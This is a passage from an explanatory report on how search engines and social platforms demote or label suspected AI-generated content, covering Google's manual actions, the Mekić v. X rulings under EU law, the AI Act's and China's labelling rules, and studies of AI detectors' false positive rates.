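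Manual actions may have become more common in 2026. Schwartz (2026), in *Is Google Issuing More Google Search Manual Action Penalties?*, reported in October that the consultant Marie Haynes had gone from almost no requests for help with these penalties to several a week. The requests concerned thin content, pure spam and scaled content, and Haynes said that most of the sites were "legitimate long standing businesses". Another consultant, Daniel Foley Carter, blamed businesses that had used AI to cut the cost of attracting search traffic, and said some sites had lost more than 90% of their traffic overnight. Both could be right, since a legitimate business can publish many worthless pages. Their accounts don't show how often Google's reviewers are wrong, and people who think they have been treated unfairly are probably more likely to hire a consultant.

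Google says that its algorithms find most spam and remove it from the results automatically, and PPC Land's *manual actions* describes this removal as silent. Site owners can request reconsideration only if they have received a notice about a manual action or a security problem, so they cannot use this process to contest an automatic loss of rank.

She can change her site and see whether it recovers. *Google Says Ranking Recovery Takes Months After SEO Issues Are Fixed* (Montti, 2026) reports Google's statement that recovery from a major automated loss can take months even after the owner has fixed the cause. If nothing has improved after six weeks, she can't tell whether she fixed the wrong thing or needs to wait longer. If she makes several changes at once to save time, a recovery won't show which of them mattered.

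### A travel blog with no impressions

In April 2025 the owner of a travel blog called Walking Around World asked for help on Google's support forum. According to the post, *No Impressions Since March 14 2025 Core Update* (2025), the site had not appeared in anyone's search results since 14 March, a loss that coincided with a core update, a broad change to Google's ranking systems. The owner had checked the file listing pages that search engines should avoid, the list of pages submitted to Google, and the settings of a search plug-in, and all seemed to be in order. The owner asked whether the site's content or configuration could be the cause.

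A technical fault could have kept Google from reading the site, though the owner's checks made that less likely. A reviewer could instead have taken manual action, which the owner could check in the Manual actions report. If that report was clear, Google's spam software could still have removed the site, or the core update could have ranked other travel pages above it.

Google may have removed a site whose impressions fall to zero, or it may only have ranked the site lower. Google counts an impression only when a link appears in results that someone sees, so a small blog that dropped from the first page to the eighth might record none for weeks, because hardly anyone looks that far. Searching for the blog by name would help to distinguish removal from a lower ranking, since a lower-ranked site should still appear for unusual searches such as its own name. It would not show why Google had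 lowered the blog.

The timing of a traffic loss doesn't prove its cause either. If traffic disappears in the same week as a core update, the update is an obvious possible cause, but so is a technical fault or a spam decision that week.

The right response depends on the cause. The owner would need to repair the site if it had a technical fault, or ask Google to review a manual action. If spam software had classified the posts as unoriginal, the owner might need to rewrite or remove many of them. If other sites were better, the posts might need only modest improvements. An owner who guesses wrongly could spend months rewriting accurate accounts of real journeys when the actual problem was a faulty setting.

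### Penalty or comparison

Even with full access to Google's systems, it would be hard to say whether some low rankings are penalties. Marta's fall from third place to thirtieth could have happened in several ways:

- Twenty-seven other beekeepers published better guides.
- Google gave originality more weight in ranking every page, and hers scored poorly on it.
- Spam software flagged her site, and Google lowered its score because of the flag.

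Lowering a page's score because of a spam flag is clearly a penalty, but few people would call it one when a page falls because better guides have appeared. The change in weights is harder to classify. It applies to every page, and a search engine has to favour some qualities over others. But Google might have chosen the new weights because raters gave poor scores to pages like Marta's, in which case it lowered those pages deliberately.

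Leerssen's definition of demotion would cover the spam flag but not the same judgement built into Google's main ranking model, although Marta would be in thirtieth place either way. If a duty to give notice depended on this definition, companies would have an incentive to build their judgements into the model. This is one reason it matters how EU law distinguishes demotion from ordinary ranking.

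Google and European publishers have had this argument over another spam rule, the site reputation policy, which covers outside material that a website hosts mainly because the site already ranks well, such as a page about casinos on a medical site. Publishers complained that the policy systematically disadvantaged them in search results and cut their advertising revenue, according to medianet's *Google ändert Spam-Richtlinien nach Druck der EU-Kommission* (2026). Google defended the policy, but after the European Commission opened a competition investigation, it stopped applying manual actions under the policy to results shown in the European Economic Area on 30 August 2026. Google still applies them elsewhere, so the same page can rank in Berlin but be missing from results in Boston, according to Rijo's *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* (2026).

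Google can still treat such pages separately in Europe. It normally presumes that a new page is about as good as the rest of its site. If it finds that a section breaks the policy, it can drop that presumption and rank the section's pages "on their own merits" against similar material. Casino pages, for example, would compete with other casino pages. Google says that classifying a section this way is not itself a ranking signal and that pages it had previously penalised are not at a disadvantage.

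Google's account implies that a casino page that drops in the rankings after losing the presumption has lost an advantage it never earned. Its publisher could reply that the page dropped because a reviewer at Google made a decision about it, and both descriptions can be accurate. The publishers' lost revenue doesn't prove unfairness, because every change in ranking moves visitors from one site to another. But outsiders can't verify Google's assurances without seeing the scores.

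Google's treatment of these cases shows that it can notify owners without settling whether it has penalised them. On its policy page, Google promises affected sites a notice and a chance to appeal, and in Europe it also promises quicker answers with more detailed reasons. Some eligible sites can take a dispute to mediation. The notices aren't always prompt. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Email Notifications For Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions No Longer Impact* that Google didn't email owners about the August change until November.

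These cases involve human review, which Google says is rare. Google could tell an owner when its spam software removes a whole site from the results or sharply lowers it. Notifying owners of every automated change in rank would be useless, since rankings move constantly. With even a one-line message, the travel blogger would have known whether to look for a spam problem or to keep checking the site's settings and its competitors.

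## Legal duties in the European Union and China

Google decides for itself when to tell a site owner about a penalty. European Union law gives social media platforms much less choice. If a platform demotes a post for breaking its rules, it must tell the author and explain why. Since September 2025, China has required any platform that suspects a post is AI-generated to say so to readers.

### A post that hid its author

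The leading European case began when software misclassified a post written by a person. Danny Mekić, a Dutch entrepreneur and PhD candidate, had about 20,000 followers on X and paid for a Premium subscription. On 11 October 2023 he posted a link to a news article about criticism of a proposed EU law to scan private chats for child abuse images. X's detection software flagged the post, which contained the Dutch word for child pornography. X then stopped suggesting his account to people who typed his name, removed his posts from search and stopped showing them to people who did not follow him.

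X did not tell him. Two days later, other users told him they could not find his account. He wrote to X and got an automatic reply that a specialist "may get back to you in select cases". On 16 October X reviewed the post, found that it broke no rule and lifted the restriction, again without telling him.

In November X emailed Mekić to explain, in general terms, that it scanned posts for child exploitation and sometimes restricted their reach. X added that safeguards were meant to spare journalists and researchers. Mekić, a researcher who had just written about the proposed law for a national newspaper, said he never received the email. X's lawyers did not tell him which post had caused the restriction until January 2024, after he had gone to court.

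### What silence cost X

Mekić represented himself in two cases at the Amsterdam District Court and, in July 2024, won most of what he asked for. The 5 July judgment, available in English as Court of Amsterdam (2024), dealt with his contract and the *Digital Services Act* (European Parliament and Council, 2022), or DSA. The DSA is the EU's main law on online platforms and had applied to X since late August 2023.

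X argued that the DSA requires reasons only for restrictions on specific pieces of information, and that it had restricted an account. The judge answered that hiding a whole account also hides the posts on it. X also argued that its three messages had explained enough. The judge found that the first contained no information about the restriction, the second was too general even if it had arrived, and the third omitted how far the restriction went and how to challenge it. Finally, X argued that sending such explanations was disproportionate because it handles so many posts. The judge answered that X had not supported this claim, and that large platforms have greater obligations under the DSA.

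The judge found that X had violated its duty to give reasons. But because Mekić by then knew why X had restricted him, the judge refused to declare the violation formally and did not order X to send a fuller explanation. X did have to give him a proper point of contact, or pay €100 a day up to €100,000. Golunova (2024), in *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*, incorrectly reports that the court declared a violation of the duty to give reasons.

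The judge also awarded him $1.87, the price of six days of his subscription. The award was for breach of contract, although Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, describes it as the first award of damages under the DSA. X's terms let it withdraw paid features at any time and for any reason, which the judge held unfair to consumers. Someone with a free account would have no fee to recover, and the court did not decide whether a platform owes damages for failing to tell a user about a restriction. In a related case, as Leerssen notes, a Belgian court awarded the politician Tom Vandendriessche €27,279.03 from Meta under data protection law for wrongful and undisclosed restrictions.

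### The right to see the labels

Mekić's other case relied on the same law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). He had asked X for all the data it held about him, including any blacklists, labels or scores. X replied by pointing him to parts of its privacy policy. In its order of 4 July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court compared this reply to setting him a picture puzzle (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024).

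The GDPR gives people extra rights when software alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. X said the decision was not automated because people had set the parameters of its detection system. The court held that it was automated because no person had taken part in the decision to restrict Mekić. The effect was significant because he used the account to promote himself professionally. A link to child abuse could also have led to a report to an American clearinghouse and trouble entering the United States, though X said it had made no such report.

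The court found that X should have told Mekić about the restriction when it imposed it, so that he could object. It did not blame X for restricting the account while X investigated.

X also denied using reputation scores and labels. Mekić produced images that showed labels on accounts, and the court did not believe the denial. (The code X published in August 2026 uses both.) The court ordered X to disclose his scores and labels, along with his record in Guano, an internal system that logs every action taken on an account. X faced a penalty of €4,000 for every day it failed to comply. But the court saw too little evidence that Mekić was on a blacklist, and said he had no right to the algorithm.

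X went back to court in 2025, according to Universiteit Leiden's *Danny Mekić and X back in court* (2025). In a separate ruling, the district court upheld penalty payments against the company, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. X handed over the Guano notes but blacked out large parts as trade secrets. Mekić had received only about 10% of his data, according to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026).

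Three Amsterdam legal scholars supported him with an unpaid expert opinion. In *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG en het beroep op gerechtvaardigde belangen*, Irion, Leerssen and Metikoš (2025) argued that the log shows the results of moderation but does not directly reveal the logic behind it, so a spammer could learn little from one user's record.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the unredacted notes before ruling on 14 April 2026. According to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), the court went through them section by section. X could not explain why showing this user his own content labels would help anyone get around its systems. The spam filter labels were few and partly out of date, and the advertising labels only reflected a level of reliability. The court allowed X to withhold employees' names. It also allowed X to give only the day of automated actions, not the exact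 time, because bots could exploit knowledge of how fast its systems respond.

Mekić's case on the right of access may be more useful than his other case to someone whom X suspects of posting AI text. Suppose Marta, the beekeeper, lives in Rotterdam and X labels her comments "llm slop". She can ask for her labels without showing that they harmed her, and X would need a concrete reason to refuse. She would probably not get the instructions given to X's language model, since the right of access doesn't extend to the algorithm.

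She would find it harder to claim the extra rights on automated decisions. Mekić could point to his career and to a grave suspicion, while her comment about bees has only lost some readers. An author demoted on LinkedIn, where people look for work, might have a better case.

Claudia van Bruggen, the Dutch state secretary for justice, told parliament in June that the appeal ruling was immediately enforceable. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*, van Bruggen (2026) wrote that the ruling shows companies can refuse access only in exceptional circumstances, although it applies existing law rather than changing it. Mekić needed two and a half years to use the right of access. Van Bruggen agreed that people should be able to use it whatever their legal knowledge or means.

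### From the rule to an outside referee

The DSA is meant to spare people that. Its duties follow a demotion from the rule that allows it to a dispute about whether the platform got it right:

1. Under Article 14, a platform must describe in its terms, in clear language, any restrictions it imposes on what users post, including its use of algorithms to make such decisions. It must apply them diligently, objectively and proportionately.
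2. Under Article 17, it must give the author a statement of reasons when it restricts a post's visibility because the post is illegal or breaks its terms. The article names demotion explicitly. The duty applies from the date of the restriction at the latest, if the platform has the author's electronic contact details.
3. Under Article 20, the author can complain to the platform, free of charge, for at least six months. The period starts when the platform informs her of the decision. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, so the platform cannot leave it entirely to software.
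4. Under Article 21, she can take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. It should normally decide within 90 days. She pays nothing or a nominal fee, but the platform does not have to accept the result.

A statement of reasons must cover what the platform did, where and for how long it applies, the facts the platform relied on, whether software detected the post or made the decision, which term the post broke and why, and how to challenge the decision. For Marta, the statement might say that the platform had stopped recommending her post on wintering hives to users anywhere in the EU, with no end date. It would give as the reason that software rated the post as AI-generated and that a named clause of the terms excludes such posts from recommendation. It would end with a link to a complaint form and mention the outside bodies and the courts.

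LinkedIn's notice that some members thought a post seemed like AI contains almost none of this, so it would not be enough if LinkedIn had limited the post for breaking its terms. Meta's promised notice comes much closer to being enough. X's Under the Hood tool gives information only to users who look for it, but Leerssen stresses that platforms must send reasons without being asked.

The remedies depend on that first message. If Marta never receives it, her six months to complain do not start, but she also does not know there is anything to complain about. The DSA also does not require a platform to restore a post's reach while it considers a complaint.

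The DSA generally exempts small firms from its duties on internal complaints and out-of-court dispute settlement. A small web forum must still give reasons, however, because Article 17 covers every service that hosts users' content.

### Does AI spam lose the right to reasons?

A platform need not give reasons if the content is "deceptive high-volume commercial content", a phrase from the DSA reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. The DSA's recitals, which explain its purpose, describe such content as spread by deliberately manipulating the service, for example with bots or fake accounts. Telling spammers how the platform caught them would help them avoid detection in future.

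The exception does not mention AI. It covers only content that is deceptive, high-volume and commercial, and much of what people call AI slop does not meet all three conditions.

| Who posts what | Deceptive | High-volume | Commercial | Does the platform owe reasons for demoting it under its terms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 fake accounts praise a diet pill in chatbot prose | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
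| A consultant posts one AI-written essay a day under her own name to win clients | Probably not | Doubtful | Yes | Probably |
| A hobbyist posts 200 labelled AI landscapes a day and earns nothing | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Marta comments on three gardening posts a week | No | No | No | Yes |

The reply bots on X are a harder case because their replies often advertise nothing, even when the accounts behind them seek paid promotion. X could argue that the whole operation is commercial, and an account holder could answer that a bland remark about productivity isn't commercial content. The reference to bots in the recitals supports X's argument when the accounts are automated, but less so when a person pastes in a chatbot's answers by hand.

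As written, the exception depends on the content itself, whatever the platform suspects. If X's software mistakes Marta for a bot, her comments are still neither high-volume nor commercial, and X owes her reasons for restricting them under its terms. But X makes the first judgement itself, and if it decides that she is a spammer, it will see no need to write to her. Users wrongly classed as spammers therefore get no message, although they need one most.

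Leerssen has suggested that judges might eventually read the exception broadly if the duty to give reasons becomes too heavy. He does not expect this soon, because platforms comply so poorly with the duty now. A broad reading would be particularly tempting for AI content, since so much of it is posted in bulk. It would also remove the notice requirement from decisions made mostly by software.

### Where moderation ends and ranking begins

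Article 17 applies only when a platform restricts a post because the post is illegal or incompatible with its terms, so a platform does not have to explain ordinary ranking. This is a larger gap than the one left by the spam exception.

Leerssen concludes that the DSA in effect prohibits shadow banning, with limited exceptions, but cannot regulate all of a platform's power over ranking. He defines demotion as an adjustment to a finished score, which regulators can look for in the code. This definition leaves out what he calls structural choices, which a platform makes for everyone about what its ranking model should reward. He also points out that platforms produce visibility as well as reduce it.

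It is unclear whether Article 17 covers LinkedIn's limit on generic posts. The limit looks like a demotion by Leerssen's definition, because LinkedIn reduces a post's reach based on a separate judgement about that post. But LinkedIn does not ban generic writing, so it could argue that generic posts are compatible with its terms and that Article 17 doesn't apply.

Article 14 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform's terms to set out any restriction it imposes on users' content. If LinkedIn has a rule that generic posts are not shown beyond first-degree contacts, that rule arguably belongs in its terms, and a post that fails it is incompatible with them, so the author should be notified. LinkedIn could reply that Article 27 deals separately with ranking and requires platforms to publish only the main parameters of their recommendation systems. On that reading, "we favour original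 posts" would be enough, and the author would not be notified.

The first reading fits the purpose of the law better. The DSA's definition of content moderation includes measures that affect a post's visibility, and its recitals mention shadow banning by name. If platforms could avoid the duty by calling their rules preferences, most would do so. But the Mekić judgment does not settle the point, because X had restricted Mekić under a policy against child exploitation, which was plainly a rule.

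It is similarly unclear whether a platform must give reasons for adding a visible AI label. A label alone does not lower a post's rank, so a platform could argue that it owes none. But the European Commission's public database of statements of reasons lists labelling among the visibility restrictions that a platform can report, along with removal and demotion.

Platforms must send their statements of reasons to that database, without personal data. It is the nearest thing to an official count of demotions, but it omits covert demotions and any that a platform classes as ordinary ranking or files under the spam exception. A platform that reports ten million demotions may therefore be more honest than one that reports none. Outsiders also cannot use the entries to work out how often an AI detector is wrong, because the entries show the platform's decision without the post.

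### Who enforces the duty

Mekić could prove his case partly because anyone could search for his name on X and see that nothing came up. Leerssen warns that a user who suspects a subtler demotion in a recommendation feed may be unable to prove it in court, and needs help from regulators, auditors and researchers who can see the platform's data.

Regulators have moved slowly on this part of the law. Mekić asked the Dutch consumer and market authority to act against X, and it refused in March 2025, partly because he was already suing. Van Bruggen defended the authority's freedom to set priorities in this way. The refusal makes sense for a single dispute that was already before a court, but it also means that users who sue a platform on their own may be less likely to get official help. A judgment about one account also does not oblige X to notify everyone else.

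The European Commission opened proceedings against Facebook and Instagram in 2024, partly over their demotion of political content and their duty to give reasons. In October 2025 it took the preliminary view that the two platforms' appeals did not seem to let users submit explanations or evidence. Such a restriction would matter a great deal to a photographer accused of using AI, because her original files are her best defence.

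The Commission imposed the first fine under the DSA, €120 million, on X in December 2025 for breaching other duties. *X Appeals EU DSA Fine* (2026) lists misleading blue check marks and poor access to data for researchers among the reasons. X has appealed. The finding on research data is indirectly relevant to demotion, because outsiders need such data to detect it.

In the Netherlands, lawyers for two digital rights groups and several queer and cultural organisations wrote to Meta in May 2026 about blocked accounts, according to Waag Futurelab's *What's beyond the ban?*. They demanded to know which rule each organisation had broken and whether a person or a machine had made the decision. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, which had applied across the EU for more than two years, already entitled users to both answers.

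In March, a Dutch appeals court upheld a ruling that Meta must let Facebook and Instagram users in the Netherlands see posts in chronological order (Reuters, *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds*, 2026). Lowering a post's score cannot move it down a chronological feed, so the ruling protects an author's reach among followers who choose that feed, but not among people who don't follow her.

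### What Article 50 requires, and of whom

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets labelling duties, which have applied since 2 August 2026. Two of these duties concern published content.

The first duty falls on providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. The duty does not cover tools that only assist with standard editing or leave the user's material substantially unchanged. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to give providers of generators already on the market before August until 2 December to comply.

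The second duty falls on deployers, the people and organisations that use an AI system professionally. They must disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as images, audio or video made or altered by AI that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. They must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty for text does not apply if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

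Much of what readers call AI slop falls outside the second duty. A hobbyist who posts chatbot poems is not a deployer, because the definition excludes personal use. A consultant who publishes AI-written career advice may not be informing the public on a matter of public interest. Even if she is, she doesn't have to disclose the use of AI if she edits the text and takes editorial responsibility for it.

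A platform that only hosts other people's posts is neither a provider nor a deployer of the AI that made them, so Article 50 does not require it to label them. Under this article, Meta has duties for images from its own generator, but not for images that people make elsewhere and upload to Instagram. The DSA requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks to society, and they may have to mark deepfakes prominently as part of this.

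None of these provisions requires a platform to rank AI content lower. Article 50 may still lead to more demotion, because machine-readable marks make AI files easier to find and platforms can use the marks for any purpose. If Snapchat reads such a mark and stops recommending a video, it is applying its own rule rather than a requirement of the AI Act. If the video breaks Snapchat's terms, it must give the creator reasons under the DSA.

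### China's three levels of certainty

China puts the duty to label directly on platforms. Its Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued in March 2025, took effect on 1 September 2025. Companies that generate content must add a visible label in many cases, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. People who post AI content must declare it. The platform checks the content and chooses among three labels, depending on the evidence.

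| What the platform finds | What it must tell readers |
|---|---|
| Metadata that identifies the file as AI-generated | The content is AI-generated |
| No such metadata, but the user declares AI use | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but a visible AI label or other traces of generation | The content is suspected of being AI-generated |

An author's declaration that content is AI-generated leads to a weaker label, with the words "may be", than metadata does. The drafters may have trusted a technical record more than a statement that the platform can't verify. But metadata can also mislead, as happened with Meta's labels in 2024. A Chinese platform that relied on the record of a minor edit could label a real photograph as AI-generated, without the "may be".

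A platform that wrongly suspects a writer of using AI will most likely place her text at the third level. Text typed into a box carries no metadata, and Marta would not declare AI use because she used none. That leaves "other traces", which in practice means whatever the platform's software treats as a sign of AI. The Measures set no maximum error rate for that software and no minimum strength for the traces. They do at least require the platform to disclose its uncertainty. "Suspected" describes a detector's score more fairly than Meta's old "Made with AI" label, although Marta might disagree if the word appeared under her name.

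A "suspected" label can also follow a file to other platforms. For all three levels, the platform must write the result into the file's metadata, together with its own name or code and a number for the content. If Marta's photograph is wrongly labelled "suspected" and someone downloads it and posts it elsewhere, the next platform may find the first platform's result in the metadata. Removing it would be risky for her, because the Measures forbid people to maliciously delete, alter or hide labels. She could say that she was correcting an error, but the platform might disagree.

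The Measures contain no special procedure for contesting a mistaken label, so Marta would have to rely on China's more general provisions on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022. These require platforms to offer a convenient way to appeal, with a stated procedure and time limits. They also require a platform to give an explanation when an algorithm has a major effect on a user's rights. A "suspected" label on a post about bees may not count as a major effect, so Marta could submit her drafts in an appeal but would have no clear right to learn what traces the software found.

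The Chinese rules leave platforms considerable discretion over the reach of AI-generated content. The Measures require labels but do not require platforms to demote labelled content. Under the 2022 provisions, a platform that finds AI-generated material without a prominent label must add one before letting the material spread further. This resembles Meta's December rule, except that the platform adds the label itself instead of waiting for the author to do so. The provisions also forbid platforms from using algorithms to block information or manipulate search rankings in order to influence public opinion or evade supervision, but this does not prevent a platform from quietly downranking AI posts because it thinks users find them tedious.

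### Reasons for the author, suspicion for the reader

The two systems give almost opposite answers to the question of who learns about a platform's suspicion.

| | EU: a demotion under the platform's terms | China: a platform's "suspected" label |
|---|---|---|
| Is the rule public? | Yes, in the terms | Yes, in the Measures |
| Does the platform tell the author? | Yes, unless the spam exception applies | She can see the label on her post |
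| Does she get a reason and an appeal? | Specific reasons, an internal complaint and an outside body | A general appeal channel |
| Does the platform tell readers? | It need not | Yes |

If a European platform mistakes Marta's post for AI-generated content and downranks it, the law requires the platform to tell her what it did and why. Her readers aren't told, so she loses reach but keeps her reputation. A Chinese platform tells Marta and her readers of its suspicion at the same time. She may keep her reach while her readers wonder whether she used AI.

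Friedmann (2026), in *Great Disappearance Acts*, compares China's provisions on recommendation algorithms with the EU's AI Act and finds that both fall short on fairness, transparency and redress. The criticism is fair for the AI Act, which gives an author whose content is downranked no means of appeal. The DSA and the GDPR together give such an author much more, at least in law.

It is easier to check compliance with the Chinese duty. Anyone can upload a file with AI metadata and see whether the platform labels it. An inspector checking whether a European platform has sent every required statement of reasons has to know which posts it demoted, and the platform holds that list. Mekić found out about the restriction on his account because his readers searched for him by name.

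## Tests of AI detectors: how often human work is flagged

If a platform's software mistakes Marta's post for AI writing, the platform may label it as suspected AI, as China requires, or demote it, in which case the EU requires the platform to give her reasons. Researchers estimate how common such mistakes are by running AI detectors on writing they know is human, usually because it predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The best commercial detectors now flag almost none of it if the passages are several hundred words long, while some free detectors flag most of it. Short posts and writing edited with AI are still harder to judge.

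### Essays by non-native speakers

An early test found that detectors often mistook non-native speakers' English for AI text. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of these essays, compared with about 5% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. Eighteen of the TOEFL essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and 89 were flagged by at least one.

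The likely cause was low perplexity, which means that a language model can easily predict each next word. AI text tends to have low perplexity because models usually generate likely words, but so does the prose of someone with a limited vocabulary. When Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to enrich the wording of the TOEFL essays, the average false positive rate fell to 12%, so non-native writers could lower their risk of being flagged by revising their work with AI. When ChatGPT simplified the wording of the American essays, the rate rose from 5% to 57%.

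The samples were small, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The 61% figure is weak evidence of how today's commercial detectors perform, but it shows that a detector can wrongly flag much of one group's writing while seeming accurate on another's.

### Commercial detectors on longer texts

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors, Pangram, Originality.ai and GPTZero, with a free one based on the language model RoBERTa. The test used 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020, including news, blog posts, reviews, novels and résumés, and matching passages from four AI models. With the cut-off in the middle of each detector's scale, Pangram flagged none of the human passages, Originality.ai flagged 0.1%, GPTZero 0.7% and the free detector 95%.

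A low false positive rate is not enough to recommend a detector, because a detector that flags nothing has a rate of zero. Jabarian and Imas suggest that an organisation first decide how many false positives it will tolerate. It can then adjust each detector to stay under that cap and compare how much AI text each one still catches. Only Pangram met a cap of 0.5% without losing accuracy.

The research group Epoch AI tested the versions of three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, that were available in June 2026. Its human sample was 495 passages of about 500 words each, by 99 well-known writers. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the passages. Originality.ai flagged 19 (4%), including 16 from fiction. All three detectors caught nearly all the AI text generated from a simple prompt, but missed 10% to 18% of the passages in which an AI model had imitated a particular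 author.

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test. Pangram's newer version flagged none of 9,687 human documents in English, and Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but Epoch AI's independent results for Pangram were just as good.

Detectors may flag human writing more often when it is new. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had classified as human. People may not have written all of those articles, so some of the flags may be correct. The comparison also can't show Pangram's own mistakes on new writing, because it uses Pangram's classifications as the standard.

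A detector that wrongly flags none of a random sample of n human texts could still plausibly have a true false positive rate as high as about 3/n. For 9,687 documents, that is 0.03%, or up to about 310 wrong flags per million human posts. This is still an excellent result, provided that the posts on a platform resemble the documents in the test.

A platform might not use the best detector, however. Desai and colleagues give Pangram's list price as five cents per 100 words, so checking a million 300-word posts would cost $150,000. A large platform could negotiate a discount, use a cheaper general-purpose model or build its own classifier, as LinkedIn did. Pangram's test results don't measure how well a platform's own classifier works.

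### Short posts

Many social media posts are much shorter than the texts in these tests. When Jabarian and Imas looked only at passages under 50 words, Pangram's false positive rate reached 2.5% for restaurant reviews, and GPTZero's reached 3.3%. Originality.ai did not score some of the passages because they were too short. The sample contained only about 160 human passages, so the exact rates are uncertain.

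Length matters because many detectors average a score over all the words in a text, and an average over a few words varies more. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, give a formula for what happens when someone sets a cut-off on longer texts and applies it to shorter ones:

false positive rate at length n = 1 − Φ(z × √(n / n₀))

Here n₀ is the length of the texts used to set the cut-off, and z is how many standard deviations the cut-off is above the average score of human-written texts of that length. Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value. For a false positive rate of 1% at length n₀, z is about 2.33. If a text is a quarter of that length, the square root halves this to about 1.16, and the false positive rate rises to about 12%.

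The formula assumes that the average human score is the same at every length, which is roughly true of the free detector Binoculars. Janga and Zhan set its cut-off to flag 5% of human texts that were 200 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). At 10 tokens, it flagged 29% of human texts. For another detector, the average shifted with length, and the share of human texts flagged fell to 1%, but it also missed more AI text.

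Setting a separate cut-off for each length brought the share of human texts that Binoculars flagged back to 5% at every length. But at 10 tokens it then caught only 11% of AI texts, compared with the 5% that random flagging would have caught. Janga and Zhan therefore propose that a detector return no result when a text is too short for a useful one. A platform that followed this advice could still act against one-line reply bots, but only by relying on their posting behaviour.

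Hidden characters can also cause false flags. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested detectors with cut-offs that allowed 1% false positives on ordinary human documents. Binoculars flagged 62% of the documents after the addition of characters labelled "zero-w." in the results table, apparently zero-width characters that readers can't see. Misspellings did not raise Binoculars' false-positive rate. A platform could avoid this problem by removing hidden characters before it scores a post.

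### Non-native writers in the 2026 tests

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) used 135,389 academic documents by non-native English speakers, each in its original form and as revised by a professional editor. On documents from 2018 to 2022, the false positive rates of 13 publicly available detectors ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for a detector based on how predictable each word is. The company that supplied the documents employs one of the researchers and forbids its editors to rewrite text with AI.

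The editors' changes raised the false positive rate of one detector, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25% to 32%, but lowered that of another, MAGE, from 17% to 8%. The writers and their subjects stayed the same, so the detectors were reacting to style. Writers who follow advice to polish their English could therefore become more or less likely to be flagged, depending on the platform.

The bias that Liang and colleagues found does not appear in every language. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) found no systematic bias against non-native writers in three kinds of detector for Czech. Grammatical mistakes made non-native speakers' essays less predictable than those of native schoolchildren. A simple detector based on word frequencies flagged 8.7% of the non-native essays and 6.2% of the native ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

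The same simple detector flagged 80% of thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021. It had been trained mostly on news and magazines, and did badly on academic prose. A platform that tested it only on essays would have missed this problem.

Detectors may do even worse in smaller languages. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested public detectors on Kazakh, and one flagged 81% of human passages. Given one human and one AI passage, that detector would usually rate the human one as more likely to be AI, so no cut-off would make it useful. A global platform would have to test its detector separately in each language.

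### Writing edited with AI

If Marta writes a post herself and asks a chatbot to correct the commas, it is debatable whether a detector is wrong to flag it. That depends partly on the platform's rule, which may forbid AI writing but allow AI proofreading. According to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), detectors that give a single score do not separate fully AI-generated prose from AI-assisted prose.

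Detectors differ widely in how they classify human writing that has been polished with AI. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) tested detectors on scientific peer reviews of this kind. Pangram classified 75% of them as human, and GPTZero only 10.5%. GPTZero would be better suited to a rule against any use of AI. If the rule allowed polishing, an organisation that punished everyone whose review GPTZero did not classify as human would punish most of the people who had used AI only to polish.

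*Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) found that after an older AI model made extremely minor changes to human texts, Pangram flagged 43% of them and GPTZero 65%. Both companies have since updated their detectors. Researchers still disagree about how detectors should classify such texts. Desai and colleagues left Pangram's results on AI-edited writing out of their scores because the benchmarks counted any text that had passed through a language model as AI prose. In one benchmark, the lightest edits typically changed only 2% of the words, while Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only after more editing than that.

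Some detectors return a "mixed" verdict for such cases. A platform that treats "mixed" as "AI" will also flag more people who used no AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested this on university application essays from before ChatGPT. GPTZero and Pangram rarely gave these essays an "AI" verdict. Counting "mixed" verdicts as well and accepting less confident ones raised GPTZero's false positive rate about tenfold.

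### Photographs

Image detectors make more mistakes than the best text detectors, at least on news pictures. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 detectors and AI models on 638 genuine photographs and 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online. False positive rates ranged from 1.4% to almost 50%. GLM-5.3-Flash had the lowest rate, flagging nine real photographs, but it detected only about half of the AI images.

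The genuine photographs included unusual public events, which might be harder to judge than Marta's picture of a honey jar. The AI images included small edits to real photographs, which most detectors missed. Detectors like these judge the picture itself, so they avoid metadata errors like Meta's but make other mistakes.

### How well people recognise AI text

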